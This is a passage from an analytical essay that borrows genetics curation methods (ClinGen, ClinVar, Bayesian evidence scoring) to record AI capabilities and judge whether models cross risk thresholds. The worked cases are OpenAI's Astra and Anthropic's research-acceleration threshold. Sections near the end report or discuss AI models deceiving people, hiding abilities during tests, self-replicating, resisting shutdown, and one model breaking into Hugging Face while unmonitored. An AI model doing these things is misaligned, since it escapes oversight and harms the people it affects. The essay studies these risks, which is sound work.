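| Elicitation improves | Carry over, with the rate as a minimum | Retest if the result matters |
| The model changes | Carry over only as a labelled inference | Don't carry over |
| Only the threshold changes | Keep, and assess again | Keep, and assess again |

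Suppose the term for writing a reproduction test at first required only that the test fail on the faulty program, and editors later added that it must also pass on the corrected one. They would create a new term, because the added requirement changes which tests count as successes. Heron's nine failures would still be failures under it. The laboratory would run the 41 successful tests on the corrected programs, and if 33 passed, Heron's score under the new term would be 66%. The laboratory wouldn't have to run Heron again if it had kept the tests Heron wrote. If it had kept only the figure of 82%, it would have to run Heron again, and the developer might have withdrawn access to the model by then.

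Saved results for each task also help when a test changes. Suppose its designers remove five of the 50 bugs as faulty. Without those results, a curator knows only that Heron's new score could be anywhere from 80% (36 of 45) to 91% (41 of 45). With them, the curator can calculate the exact score. If the designers add bugs instead, the laboratory has to run only the new ones.

Better elicitation mainly calls into question old results in which a model failed. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and promises to reassess its evaluations as techniques improve. Retesting makes most sense for models that came close to succeeding at something dangerous and that are still in use or have public weights. For a withdrawn model, a curator can usually just note that the failure predates the better method.

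OpenAI is less cautious about changes to the model. Under version 2, if it distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below High, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This applies the original model's failure to reach High to the new model, which GO's rules for copying annotations would forbid. It may be a sensible way to ration testing, especially for compressed models, which are unlikely to be more capable than the original, but fine-tuning can add abilities. Either way, the new model's record should be "never tested" until somebody tests it.

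Some changes to a threshold require new tests, because the old ones didn't measure what the new threshold depends on. If the comparison group in an uplift trial used last year's chatbot, the results can't be recalculated to show how much the model helps relative to the tools of 2021.

At GO, the editors who retire a term don't do all the resulting work, since the annotation groups help review the affected records. It would be fairer for whoever makes a change to pay for the work it creates. The capability ontology's maintainers would pay for rechecking records after they redefine a term, which would also discourage them from redefining terms lightly. A developer that rewrites its thresholds or updates its model would pay for any tests the change requires.

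The rule works badly for elicitation, because a government institute that published a better method would have to pay for the repeat tests. In that case the developer should pay for as long as it offers the model, since it earns money from the model and can run it without safeguards. The cost depends heavily on the kind of test. The fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy network used about $50 of computing, while repeating an uplift trial means recruiting new volunteers. For models with public weights, the original developer may have little reason to pay years later, so public testers would probably have to choose the few results worth checking again.

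## How should disputes over a category be settled?

How to settle a dispute over a category depends on what people disagree about. If two groups use the same word differently, editors can give each meaning its own term. If the groups disagree about facts, they can compare their data and keep the disagreement on record until somebody resolves it. More evidence won't settle a dispute about what a category is for, so somebody has to make a decision and explain it. Clinical geneticists have good procedures for the first two kinds of dispute, and an ontology of AI capabilities could copy most of them.

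### Why GO's categories change

*How the gene ontology evolves* (Leonelli, Diehl and colleagues, 2011) identifies five circumstances that made editors change the biological content of the Gene Ontology (GO). The AI cases in the table are invented.

| Circumstance | Example from GO | Comparable case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A term turns out to be in the wrong place | GO classed all serotonin secretion as a kind of neurotransmitter secretion, but in inflammation serotonin acts on cells other than neurons | "Evading detection" is listed under cyberattacks, and then a chemistry test needs it too |
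| The ontology's scope expands | GO placed certain enzyme complexes in the mitochondrion, and then added bacteria, which have the enzymes but no mitochondria | Terms for single models have to cover teams of agents |
| Communities use a word differently | "Gametogenesis" meant making eggs and sperm to animal biologists, but to plant biologists it meant making the stage of a plant's life that produces them | Two testers mean different things by "hardened" |
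| Scientists discover something | GO defined the cytoskeleton as a feature of eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus, but researchers found one in bacteria | The definition of a full cyberattack lists seven stages, and a model succeeds without one of them |
| The relations are too crude | GO made every regulating process a part of the process it regulates, although some act from outside | Disabling an alarm can help an attack but isn't a step in every attack |

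The dispute over gametogenesis was about wording, and editors resolved it by clarifying the definition and adding a separate term, "gametophyte development", for plants. The serotonin and cytoskeleton changes were about facts, and biologists had little reason to resist them once the evidence was clear. Such changes can still be slow. GO discussed a major revision of its immune system terms in 2005 and completed it in September 2006.

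None of the five circumstances is a dispute about a category's purpose, probably because nobody gains or loses much from where GO puts serotonin. Such disputes would be more common in an ontology of AI capabilities, because a developer might have to delay a release depending on where editors draw the boundary of a term.

### When to lump and when to split

The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health, assesses the evidence that particular genes cause particular diseases. Before weighing the evidence, its curators have to decide what counts as one disease, which is often unclear. *Generating Clinical-Grade Gene–Disease Validity Classifications Through the ClinGen Data Platforms* (Wright, Thaxton and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 30% of the genes linked to single-gene diseases are associated with two or more conditions.

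ClinGen's rule is to lump by default. Thaxton, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Lumping versus splitting*, tell curators to treat a gene's conditions as one disease unless there are clear reasons to separate them. Curators consider four things:

- *Assertion.* Have experts or the main disease catalogues already named more than one condition? The fact that laboratories include the gene in their tests for a particular symptom isn't enough.
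- *Mechanism.* Do the conditions arise in different ways, for example because one mutation disables a protein and another makes it overactive? If nobody knows, that is a strong reason to lump.
- *Variation between patients.* If relatives with the same mutation have different symptoms, the conditions are probably one variable disease. If each mutation consistently produces its own set of symptoms, they may be separate.
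- *Inheritance.* Does it matter whether a person has one faulty copy of the gene or two? With the gene *LDLR*, one faulty copy causes high cholesterol in adulthood and two cause a severe form in childhood. ClinGen treats these as one disease of varying severity.

A panel of experts then makes the decision, in some cases by a vote, as *The ClinGen Syndromic Disorders Gene Curation Expert Panel* describes.

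The default exists because splitting a category divides the evidence for it. Some ClinGen panels had assessed single symptoms of a syndrome separately, which made a gene's links to those symptoms look weaker than the evidence for the whole syndrome justified. This can harm patients. US guidelines recommend that disease-focused tests include only genes with at least moderate evidence, so a laboratory could leave out a gene that causes the syndrome.

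The same would happen with AI tests. Suppose Heron, the imaginary coding model, fails all 60 attempts at a task. By the formula for repeated failures, its success rate is at most 4.9%, at 95% confidence. If editors split the task into six terms with ten attempts each, the limit for each term is 26%, which is too weak to be useful. But lumping can also mislead. If Heron had a 20% success rate at one of the six kinds of task, it would still have an 11% chance of failing all ten attempts, and readers who saw only the pooled limit of 4.9% would miss this ability. Editors should lump by default but keep the result for each task, so that they can split the term later.

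*ClinGen lumping and splitting* (Toro, 2025) explains that Mondo, the disease ontology, aims to represent every view in a dispute rather than choose one. For example, one catalogue lists two eye diseases that involve the gene *RPE65*, while a ClinGen panel considers them one. Mondo added a broader term for the panel's disease and made the two older terms subtypes of it. When a panel wants to split a disease, Mondo adds narrower terms under the existing one. The paper *Mondo* adds that user groups can also have their own preferred names while sharing the same structure. This approach works well for disputes about how broad a term should be, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to choose one of the terms for a rule.

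### "Disputed" and "refuted" claims

Once the disease is defined, ClinGen grades the claim that the gene causes it. Curators score the evidence, and experts approve the final level. ClinGen's *Gene Clinical Validity Curation Process Standard Operating Procedure* (2022) describes these levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Definitive | Researchers and clinics have repeatedly shown the link, and it has held up, in general for at least three years |
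| Strong | At least two independent studies provide strong evidence |
| Moderate | There is some convincing genetic evidence, perhaps without independent confirmation |
| Limited | The link is plausible, but the evidence is too thin for "moderate" |
| No known disease relationship | Nobody has reported evidence that the gene causes the disease in people |
| Disputed | Somebody claimed a link, but the original evidence no longer looks compelling or other evidence conflicts with it |
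| Refuted | The evidence against the link significantly outweighs any evidence for it |

ClinGen doesn't allow curators to use the label "limited" when none of the evidence is compelling. Otherwise a claim with no real support would look like a weak but promising one.

Evidence for a claim can fail because the effect had another cause. Researchers linked the gene *GJB6* to deafness because some patients were missing a stretch of DNA there. The claim was refuted because the missing stretch also contained a region that controls another gene, *GJB2*, which was already known to cause deafness. A tester could make the same mistake by crediting a model with something that one of its tools did.

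Suppose a laboratory reports that Heron can write load tests, and a second laboratory discovers that the scoring software accepted any file that ran. The claim is then disputed, because the evidence no longer supports it but nobody has shown that Heron can't do the task. If Heron then fails 300 well-designed attempts, curators could call the claim refuted, at least for that setup and for success rates above 1%. The term "writing a load test" would not change. ClinGen's levels apply to claims that use a category, so they can't settle whether the category itself is good.

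Weak claims can persist for years if nobody grades the evidence for them. *Reappraisal of Reported Genes for Sudden Arrhythmic Death* reviewed 21 genes that accredited laboratories routinely tested for Brugada syndrome, a heart condition that can cause sudden death. Its expert reviewers found definitive evidence for one gene and classed the other 20 as disputed.

### Conflicts on public display

ClinVar, a public archive run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), collects laboratories' judgements about whether genetic variants cause disease. When laboratories disagree, ClinVar publishes each judgement and labels the variant as having conflicting classifications. Under NCBI's *review status*, a variant gets one star if laboratories explained their criteria but disagree, and two if they agree. A judgement by an approved expert panel gets three stars, and one from a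 practice guideline gets four. NCBI gives these two kinds of judgement precedence over those of ordinary laboratories.

Conflicts are fairly rare across the whole archive. In *Major Causes of Conflicting Interpretations of Variant Pathogenicity in Rare Disease*, Lazareva, Barbitoff and colleagues (2024) examined about 2.3 million variants in genes linked to inherited diseases and found that 5.7% had a conflict at some point between 2018 and 2024. About 10% of those conflicts (13,528 of 131,092) had ended by April 2024.

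The 5.7% understates how often laboratories disagree, because a variant that only one laboratory has classified can't have a conflict. *SpadaHC*, a Spanish database of variants in hereditary cancer genes, had 2,469 variants that at least two laboratories had classified. The laboratories disagreed on 31.3% of them with five categories, from "benign" to "pathogenic", and on 16.4% with three. The disagreement mattered clinically for only 3.4%. An AI ontology with fine grades of capability would similarly record many disputes that don't affect any decision.

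Laboratories can resolve many of their conflicts over how to classify genetic variants. In *BRCA1 Norway*, hospitals at first disagreed on 38 of 126 variants in a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer. After each hospital reassessed its own classifications, 18 conflicts remained, and online meetings reduced these to 13. *Reasons and Resolutions for Inconsistent Variant Interpretation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger effort with 242 conflicts. Reanalysis with newer data settled 112 of them, and sharing laboratories' internal data could settle another 70.

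The remaining conflicts are often about how to apply the rules. One criterion in the shared guideline requires a variant to have an "extremely low frequency" in the population, which some laboratories took to mean 0.1% and others 0.5% or 1%. This dispute is about wording rather than facts, and editors could end it by putting a number in the definition.

AI testers could follow the same order. They would first check that both results concern the same model and setup, then compare transcripts, and only then argue about the definition. Some transcripts would be too dangerous to publish. Geneticists have a similar problem, because patients often haven't consented to having their details published. *Rapid communication of efforts to resolve differences or update variant interpretations* (Rehm, 2018) explains that ClinVar's conflict alerts prompt laboratories to contact each other and exchange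 those details directly.

Curators would also need to decide which conflicts to review first. *ClinGen Curation of ClinVar* reports more than 28,000 medically significant conflicts in ClinVar. ClinGen's curators start with those that could change a patient's care, and they can flag a record if, for example, it is an outlier without enough evidence (NCBI lists the common reasons). For AI, the most urgent conflicts would be those whose outcome determines whether a model has crossed a threshold.

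### Gaming disorder

The World Health Organization (WHO) added gaming disorder to the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), which member states adopted in 2019. The diagnosis requires that a person has lost control over gaming, gives it priority over other activities and keeps playing despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least a year.

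A group of scholars objected to the proposal in an open letter in 2016. They argued that the research was poor and that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drug addiction and gambling. They also worried about effects such as stigma for healthy players and unnecessary treatment for children whose parents were alarmed about games. Supporters replied that people were already seeking help, and that a recognised diagnosis would help clinics treat them and researchers study the problem.

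Better research could show how many people fit the definition and whether gaming causes their problems or results from, say, depression, but it couldn't settle the whole dispute. Suppose 200 of 10,000 players have a serious problem, and doctors using the new diagnosis would identify 180 of them but also wrongly diagnose 294 healthy players. Both sides could accept these figures and still disagree about whether helping the 180 justifies the harm to the 294.

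The WHO could end the official dispute because it has the authority to decide what goes into the classification. The American Psychiatric Association was more cautious. In 2013 it listed "Internet gaming disorder" in its manual as a condition for further study, which gave researchers a shared definition without making it an official diagnosis. Editors of an AI ontology could likewise define a contested category and list it for further study without officially adopting it.

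### Should an ontology describe reality or record usage?

Ontology builders also disagree about what their terms refer to. Smith describes a tradition, going back to Plato and Aristotle, in which general terms refer to universals, which are what all instances of a kind have in common. Scientific laws link these universals to one another. Smith and Werner Ceusters argued in 2010 that ontologies should represent kinds that exist in reality, as the best current science describes them, rather than the concepts in people's minds.

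Gary Merrill (a different person from the Merrell who helped define "capability") replied that this metaphysics is not useful. Roughly, scientists who don't believe in universals can build the same ontology, and believing in them doesn't help anyone decide which terms to include. Merrill was criticizing the philosophical argument, but the reply also fits a more practical view, that a term should be included if it is useful to the people who need it.

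When editors change a definition, it matters whether the term refers to a real kind of thing or means whatever people use it to mean. The Gene Ontology (GO) deleted the word "eukaryotic" from its definition of the cytoskeleton and kept the term, although the new definition covered more things. A realist can defend this as a correction, because the term had always referred to the same kind of structure and biologists had been wrong about which cells have it. If usage determines meaning, then the term's meaning changed, and under the OBO Foundry's rule it should have had a new identifier.

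For AI, the realist's defence would be easy to abuse. A company could narrow its definition of a "hardened" target and call the change a correction. But what counts as hardened is partly a convention, so there is no independent fact that would make the new definition correct. Editors should treat a term like this as a new term whenever what it covers changes.

Each view also suggests a test for whether a contested category deserves a term. A realist would ask whether the category matches a real pattern, for example whether models that do well on one test of persuasion also do well on others. Someone who wants to record usage would include "harmful manipulation" because a law or policy mentions it and people will look it up. An AI ontology can use both tests if it keeps two lists. The first would contain capability terms, each of which would have to match a real pattern. The second would contain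 the categories in laws and policies, with mappings to the capability terms.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of its four original risk categories until 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* moved it outside the framework. The company now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't specify in the announcement which of these criteria persuasion fails. It may well be the last, since propaganda usually works gradually and people can respond to it. OpenAI handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

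By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It applies to models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The EU's code of practice also covers harmful manipulation.

This disagreement is partly about words. "Persuasion" includes giving someone a good argument, whereas "manipulation" usually implies deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. It is also partly about facts, such as how strongly models influence people and how long the effect lasts. The rest is about what the policies are for. OpenAI limits its framework to sudden or irreversible harm, and experiments can't show that this scope is wrong.

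ClinGen's four questions help with the first two parts. Developers and the EU have already named more than one category, which is a reason to look closer. The mechanisms seem to differ, since honest argument depends on evidence and manipulation often doesn't. Curators would then check whether the same models are good at both. Inheritance has no equivalent in AI, but curators could ask instead whether the ability depends on the setup, such as one message or weeks of conversation. Until there are good answers, the default is one broad term, with narrower ones marked as provisional:

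| Entry | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a person's beliefs or decisions through communication | Capability term | Accepted |
| Doing so with accurate information and sound arguments | Narrower term | Provisional |
| Doing so with false or misleading claims | Narrower term | Provisional |
| Persuasion (OpenAI, 2023) | Policy category, mapped to the broad term | Retired by OpenAI |
| Harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Policy category, mapped to the broad term, with a note on context and expected harm | In use |

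The capability terms don't include the word "harmful" because the same ability can do good or harm. For example, a model that can talk people out of a false belief about vaccines might also be able to talk them into one.

A shared term for persuasion would be useful even though it wouldn't make OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree on whether to set a capability threshold. OpenAI can reasonably argue that rules for its products address persuasion more directly than a threshold would. Google DeepMind can reply that such rules don't bind anyone who steals a model's weights, and that a threshold gives a developer a reason to keep testing. With a shared term, evidence about persuasion would stay on record whichever policies cover persuasion, and if OpenAI changed its mind, it could start from other testers' results.

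### Autonomous replication and deception

OpenAI made autonomous replication a research category because it doesn't yet meet the criteria for tracking, and the company wants to develop better threat models and tests first. The case for stricter treatment is that a developer may be unable to withdraw a model that has copied itself onto computers the developer doesn't control. The harm could then be irreversible, and irreversibility is one of OpenAI's reasons for tracking a capability. SB 53 and the EU's code also cover loss of control.

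Much of the confusion comes from the word "replication". One tester might count a model that copies its files to another folder, while another might require it to obtain computing power, start the copy and keep it running. These steps use different skills, so editors have good reason to split the category, but they should also keep a term for the complete activity. Resisting shutdown belongs in a different category because it depends largely on a model's propensities.

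People who want a single category for deception can point out that all its forms leave overseers unable to trust what a model tells them. Others would split it because bluffing in a game, hiding an ability during a test and lying to a user may have little in common. People also disagree about whether a model needs intentions to deceive anyone. Editors can mostly avoid this dispute by adapting Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying to do something. Deception is a good explanation of a model's false statements if they stop when they no longer serve its goal, but if the model makes them regardless, it is probably just mistaken. The ontology could then have a broad term for the ability to deceive and a narrower one for hiding abilities in tests, with the tendency to do either recorded separately.

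### Would standard terms freeze an immature science?

A standard vocabulary could harm a field this young. Testers would build benchmarks for the activities that have terms, funders would pay for those benchmarks, and a law might cite a term's identifier. A bad category would then become harder to remove each year, even if most researchers no longer believed in it.

The ontology can record how settled each term and claim is. ClinGen's classifications remain provisional until an expert panel approves them, and Wright and colleagues describe a process for periodically re-evaluating every claim that isn't yet definitive or refuted. In 2019, after a survey of geneticists, ClinGen also renamed one of its classification levels from "no reported evidence" to "no known disease relationship".

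Labelling terms as accepted or provisional answers the objection inside the database, but it doesn't control how people use those terms. Labels work best when a rule depends on them, as with the US recommendation to leave genes with less than moderate evidence off disease-focused tests. Developers and lawmakers could similarly base thresholds only on accepted terms, but some of the most serious risks may involve provisional ones. A policy that has to use a provisional term should quote its full definition and set a date for reviewing it, so that a later change to the ontology doesn't change the policy unnoticed.

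Recording a term's status also doesn't help with abilities that have no term. Funders would have to reserve some money for open-ended testing to find these, and the database would need a place for results that fit no existing term. Editors could review those results every few months and add a provisional term when several testers report the same kind of ability.

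## Can recorded evidence show that a model has crossed a threshold?

Recorded evidence can show that a model has very likely crossed a threshold, as long as the threshold describes something people can test. It can't determine what the threshold's wording means, or how sure a developer should be before acting. Clinical geneticists have a method for turning coded evidence into a probability, and the arithmetic would work equally well for AI. But the method needs a weight for each kind of evidence, and nobody has the collection of AI models with known abilities needed to set those weights.

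### How geneticists add up evidence

When a laboratory finds an unfamiliar variant in a patient's gene, it has to judge whether the variant causes disease. In 2015 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published 28 criteria for making this judgment. Each criterion has a code and a strength, and rules specify which combinations classify a variant as "pathogenic" or "likely pathogenic".

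Sean Tavtigian and colleagues showed in 2018 that these rules behave almost like a calculation in probability. They later simplified the calculation to a points system:

| Strength | Points | Multiplies the odds by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | Several computer programs predict that the variant does damage |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | The variant is in a part of the protein where harmful variants cluster |
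| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | A well-established laboratory test shows damage |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | The variant destroys the gene's product, and losing that product is known to cause the disease |

Evidence that a variant is harmless gets negative points. The laboratory adds up the points and converts the total into a factor:

odds factor = 350^(points/8)

It then multiplies this factor by the prior odds, the odds before anyone looks at the evidence. Tavtigian and colleagues use a prior probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. Six points give a factor of 80.9, so the odds become 9 to 1 (80.9 ÷ 9) and the probability 0.90. Ten points give a factor of 1,514, odds of 168 to 1 and a probability of 0.994. A variant counts as likely pathogenic at a probability of about 0.90 or higher, and as pathogenic above 0.99.

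The number 350 was chosen to make the scale fit these cut-offs. Moving from odds of 1:9 to 9:1 multiplies the odds by 81. If a six-point change does this, an eight-point change must multiply them by 81^(8/6), or about 350.

Writing the 2015 rules as arithmetic also exposed two mistakes. The rules classified a variant with two strong results as pathogenic, although those eight points give a probability of only 0.975. They classified a variant with one very strong and one moderate result as merely likely pathogenic, although those ten points give 0.994. The other 16 combinations were consistent.

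### The same sum for an AI model

Suppose a policy sets a threshold at resolving reported bugs without help, and the developer wants to know whether Heron, the imaginary coding model, has crossed it. Heron repaired most of the bugs in a large program it had never seen, which counts as a strong result. Its benchmark results on locating faults and on writing reproduction tests each count as moderate. With the geneticists' weights and prior, the three results total eight points, which gives a probability of 0.975 that Heron has crossed the threshold.

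Then a curator notices that both benchmarks ran in the same code editor and used the same scoring software. If that software passes work it should fail, both results are wrong for the same reason. Counting the two benchmarks as one piece of evidence leaves six points, and the probability drops to 0.90. In genetics, this would move a variant from well inside the "likely pathogenic" range to its lower edge. Someone who had only the two scores, without the setup fields, would have no reason to make the correction.

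The prior matters as much as the evidence. Eight points put the probability that Heron is over the threshold at 0.997 if the prior was 0.5, and at 0.78 if it was 0.01. A small model shouldn't start from the same prior of 0.10 as the successor to a model that only just missed the threshold.

### Where would the weights come from?

Geneticists can check the weight they give to evidence against variants whose effects they already know. If a laboratory test flags 80% of known harmful variants and 5% of known harmless ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a variant is harmful by 16, slightly less than a strong result would. Under ClinGen's 2019 recommendations, a test must be checked against at least 11 known variants to count as moderate evidence, unless the laboratory has done a more rigorous statistical analysis.

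An equivalent check for AI would need several models that definitely could carry out a task such as a full attack on a hardened network, and several that definitely couldn't. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical for cybersecurity, and its label came from the same tests that the check would calibrate, so relying on it would be circular. Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because a developer's successive models share data, methods and often weaknesses.

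GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, and neither did GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. These scores alone can't show whether Astra's Critical label is right. The label is wrong if the Elite challenges are what "hardened" means, but if it is right, failing those challenges is no evidence against being Critical.

Testers have two partial substitutes. They could calibrate their tests on harmless activities, where they can put a model to work and see whether it succeeds. For example, if models that pass the reproduction-test benchmark go on to resolve real bugs, the benchmark deserves its weight as evidence. Once everyone agrees that a model can do something, testers could also check its predecessors' results to see which tests gave early warning. Neither method would help much with biological weapons, because the final check of a model's capability would be a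 catastrophe or a crime.

Until better data exist, curators would do best to publish the evidence and its dependencies without a total, and anyone who wants a total can calculate one using their own weights.

### Networks for faults that tests share

Counting two related tests once is a crude correction, since the second test usually adds some information. A better correction uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes.

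Suppose there is a 10% chance that Heron's scoring software is faulty and passes every model on both benchmarks. If the software works, a capable model passes each benchmark 90% of the time and an incapable model 10% of the time. A capable model then passes both with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.829, and an incapable one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109. Passing both therefore multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 7.6, compared with 4.8 for one pass and 23 for two unrelated passes. With the strong result added, the probability that the model is capable is 0.94. It would be 0.91 if the two passes were counted as one, and 0.98 if they were treated as unrelated.

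*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks for the larger task of estimating the risk itself. It reviews companies' cyber thresholds and concludes that many rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are weakly linked to evidence about real attacks. The threshold wording it collects also leaves baselines and scope unclear. Amazon compares a model's help with other public research and tools, while Microsoft asks for "meaningful uplift" without naming a comparison. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new zero-days, so a tester would first have to establish the current cost. Meta counts large-scale scams as a cyber risk, whereas most of the others describe only hacking.

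Their case study is phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving away money or passwords. They break the risk into measurable variables, such as how convincing the messages are, how many an attacker can send and how well countermeasures work, and then recombine them. A developer could use a network like this for a threshold that depends on expected harm, such as Google DeepMind's. After a new test result, the developer would update one variable and recalculate.

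The drawback is that every arrow needs a number, and for AI most of these would be experts' guesses. The 10% chance of faulty software in the Heron example is a guess too. But readers can see it and try another value, which they can't do when a company says it weighed the evidence "all together".

### A profile instead of a score

Other researchers have tried to make results comparable by running the same tests on every model. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological hazards. They measured how much hazardous knowledge a model reveals in multiple-choice questions, how well it resists another AI's repeated attempts to talk it into misbehaving, and how usable its harmful answers are when it complies. For the last measure, they also report how often the model doesn't comply.

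Jin and colleagues present these results as one profile and decline to add them up, because the units differ and one stage doesn't determine another. A single score would also have hidden the differences between stages. Models with similar knowledge differed a lot in how well they held out, and the models that held out best didn't give less usable answers when they gave in. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every family of models, while the severity of harmful answers stayed within a band of 8.6 points out of 100.

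The profile can rank models but can't show that one has crossed a threshold. An AI judge did the scoring. When three experts scored a sample of the same material, the judge's ranking was similar to theirs, but its scores were higher by 23.8 points for holding out and 18.4 for harm. If a regulator set a limit of 60 for harm, a model that the judge scored at 70 would probably get about 52 from the experts. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only for comparisons. They also leave out long autonomous tasks, so even an accurate score would be little help in deciding whether a model had reached a threshold like OpenAI's Critical.

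An ontology would need to split the profile back into its parts, recording what a model knows separately from how well its safeguards work. Some services also silently dropped requests before the model answered, in one case 78.6% of them, which is a result about the service rather than the model.

### When is a probability high enough to act?

Even a reliable probability doesn't tell a developer what to do. A developer can make two mistakes: it can pay for safeguards that it didn't need, or it can go without safeguards that it did need. Suppose the safeguards cost F, and would prevent harm worth H if the model has crossed the threshold. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, so when p × H > F. The cut-off is therefore

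p = F / H

| Situation | Cost of acting | Harm prevented if the model has crossed | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| The same safeguards, half as effective | $50 million | $500 million | 10% |
| Extra monitoring only | $5 million | $500 million | 1% |
| Full safeguards, but the developer counts only a tenth of the harm | $50 million | $100 million | 50% |

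The figures are invented, but the pattern should hold widely. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, the cut-off is far below the 0.90 that geneticists require before they call a variant likely pathogenic. The dispute over whether Heron's benchmarks count once or twice wouldn't affect the decision on full safeguards, since 0.90 and 0.975 are both far above the 5% cut-off. Even the prior of 10% is above it, so a developer in that position should act by default and would need evidence against the capability to justify doing nothing.

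The last row shows why it matters who chooses the cut-off. Most of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on people other than the developer. A company that counted only its own losses could look at the same evidence as a regulator and agree on the probability, but require it to be ten times as high before acting.

Developers risk underestimating what a model can do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

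### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI tightened security for Astra on 7 August 2026, more than three weeks before it designated the model as Critical. OpenAI said that between those dates it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitored. The Hugging Face break-in was also a reason for some of these measures.

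This order makes sense if the cut-off for temporary precautions is low. But OpenAI's wording in August, "cannot rule out", could mean a probability of 5% or 60%, and the company gave no figure. A figure would have let outsiders judge how cautious it was being.

A model can reach Critical by either of two routes: zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or a complete, novel attack on hardened targets. Here is the main published evidence, with the codes for a benchmark (AB), expert red-teaming (RT) and a long agentic task (AT):

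| Evidence | Code | Route | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | AB | Exploits | A perfect score at turning known flaws into exploits | Astra may have seen the answers in training |
| OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench | AB | Exploits | Much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 recent flaws; used two zero-days along the way | All 20 flaws are in one piece of software, V8 |
| Expert-led assessment | RT | Exploits | Took over a computer through a hardened browser; gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account | How much the experts contributed |
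| AISI's Zero Energy, December | AT | Whole attack | Broke through in every completed run | A setup error gave a head start, and nobody was defending |
| Irregular's real-world challenges | AT | Exploits | 86 of 226 solved, none of them Elite | "Fully hardened" may be a stricter standard |

OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built the newer benchmark from flaws that had become public between June and August. That was a good response, but the two benchmarks share a design, so a curator shouldn't count them as independent. The two zero-days are better evidence than either score, because the threshold concerns flaws that nobody has reported. OpenAI's benchmark results also come from a version of Astra with special access for defensive security work, so a curator should record them separately from results for the ordinary product.

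Coded records would have shown which route OpenAI thought Astra had taken. In its announcement, OpenAI lists both routes and then concludes that "Astra meets the critical threshold", but nearly all the evidence it gives is about exploits. The AISI test, three months later, was the first strong public evidence on whole attacks, and it came from a government body rather than the developer. AISI thinks its result supports the Critical rating. The result is also a big change from April, when, according to AISI, the best model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the easier simulated attack.

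Even with better records, someone would have had to decide whether two kinds of target, a browser and an operating system, count as "many", and whether a browser is a "critical system". OpenAI probably had more examples than it published. The word "novel" is just as hard to apply. AISI hadn't planted a route into its network, so the models must have found their own, but an unplanned route can still consist of familiar methods.

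I can't confidently repeat my sum from the Heron example here because nobody knows the weights. Still, the exploits in hardened software and AISI's later result come from different testers, targets and setups, so a single fault is unlikely to explain both. The designation looks well supported, more so in December than in September.

### Anthropic's decision on faster research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to assess because a forecast can be enough to cross it. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the rule, the company must observe *or expect* a doubled pace, and AI must plausibly be the cause. The decision took shape over about three months:

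- *August.* Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it called exceeding two "plausible".
- *5 November.* METR published the results of more than eleven weeks inside the company and estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before.
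- *9 November.* Anthropic wrote in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
- *10 November.* In a securities filing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true, even though they seem to conflict, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. A database would store them as separate records with different bearers and evidence codes.

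Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

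If the uncertainty follows roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 1.9 with that interval means about a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2. Two further choices could change the answer:

- *The baseline.* METR compared recent progress with a 19-month period, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If the fastest stretch was 10% faster than the average for those months, 1.9 becomes 1.7.
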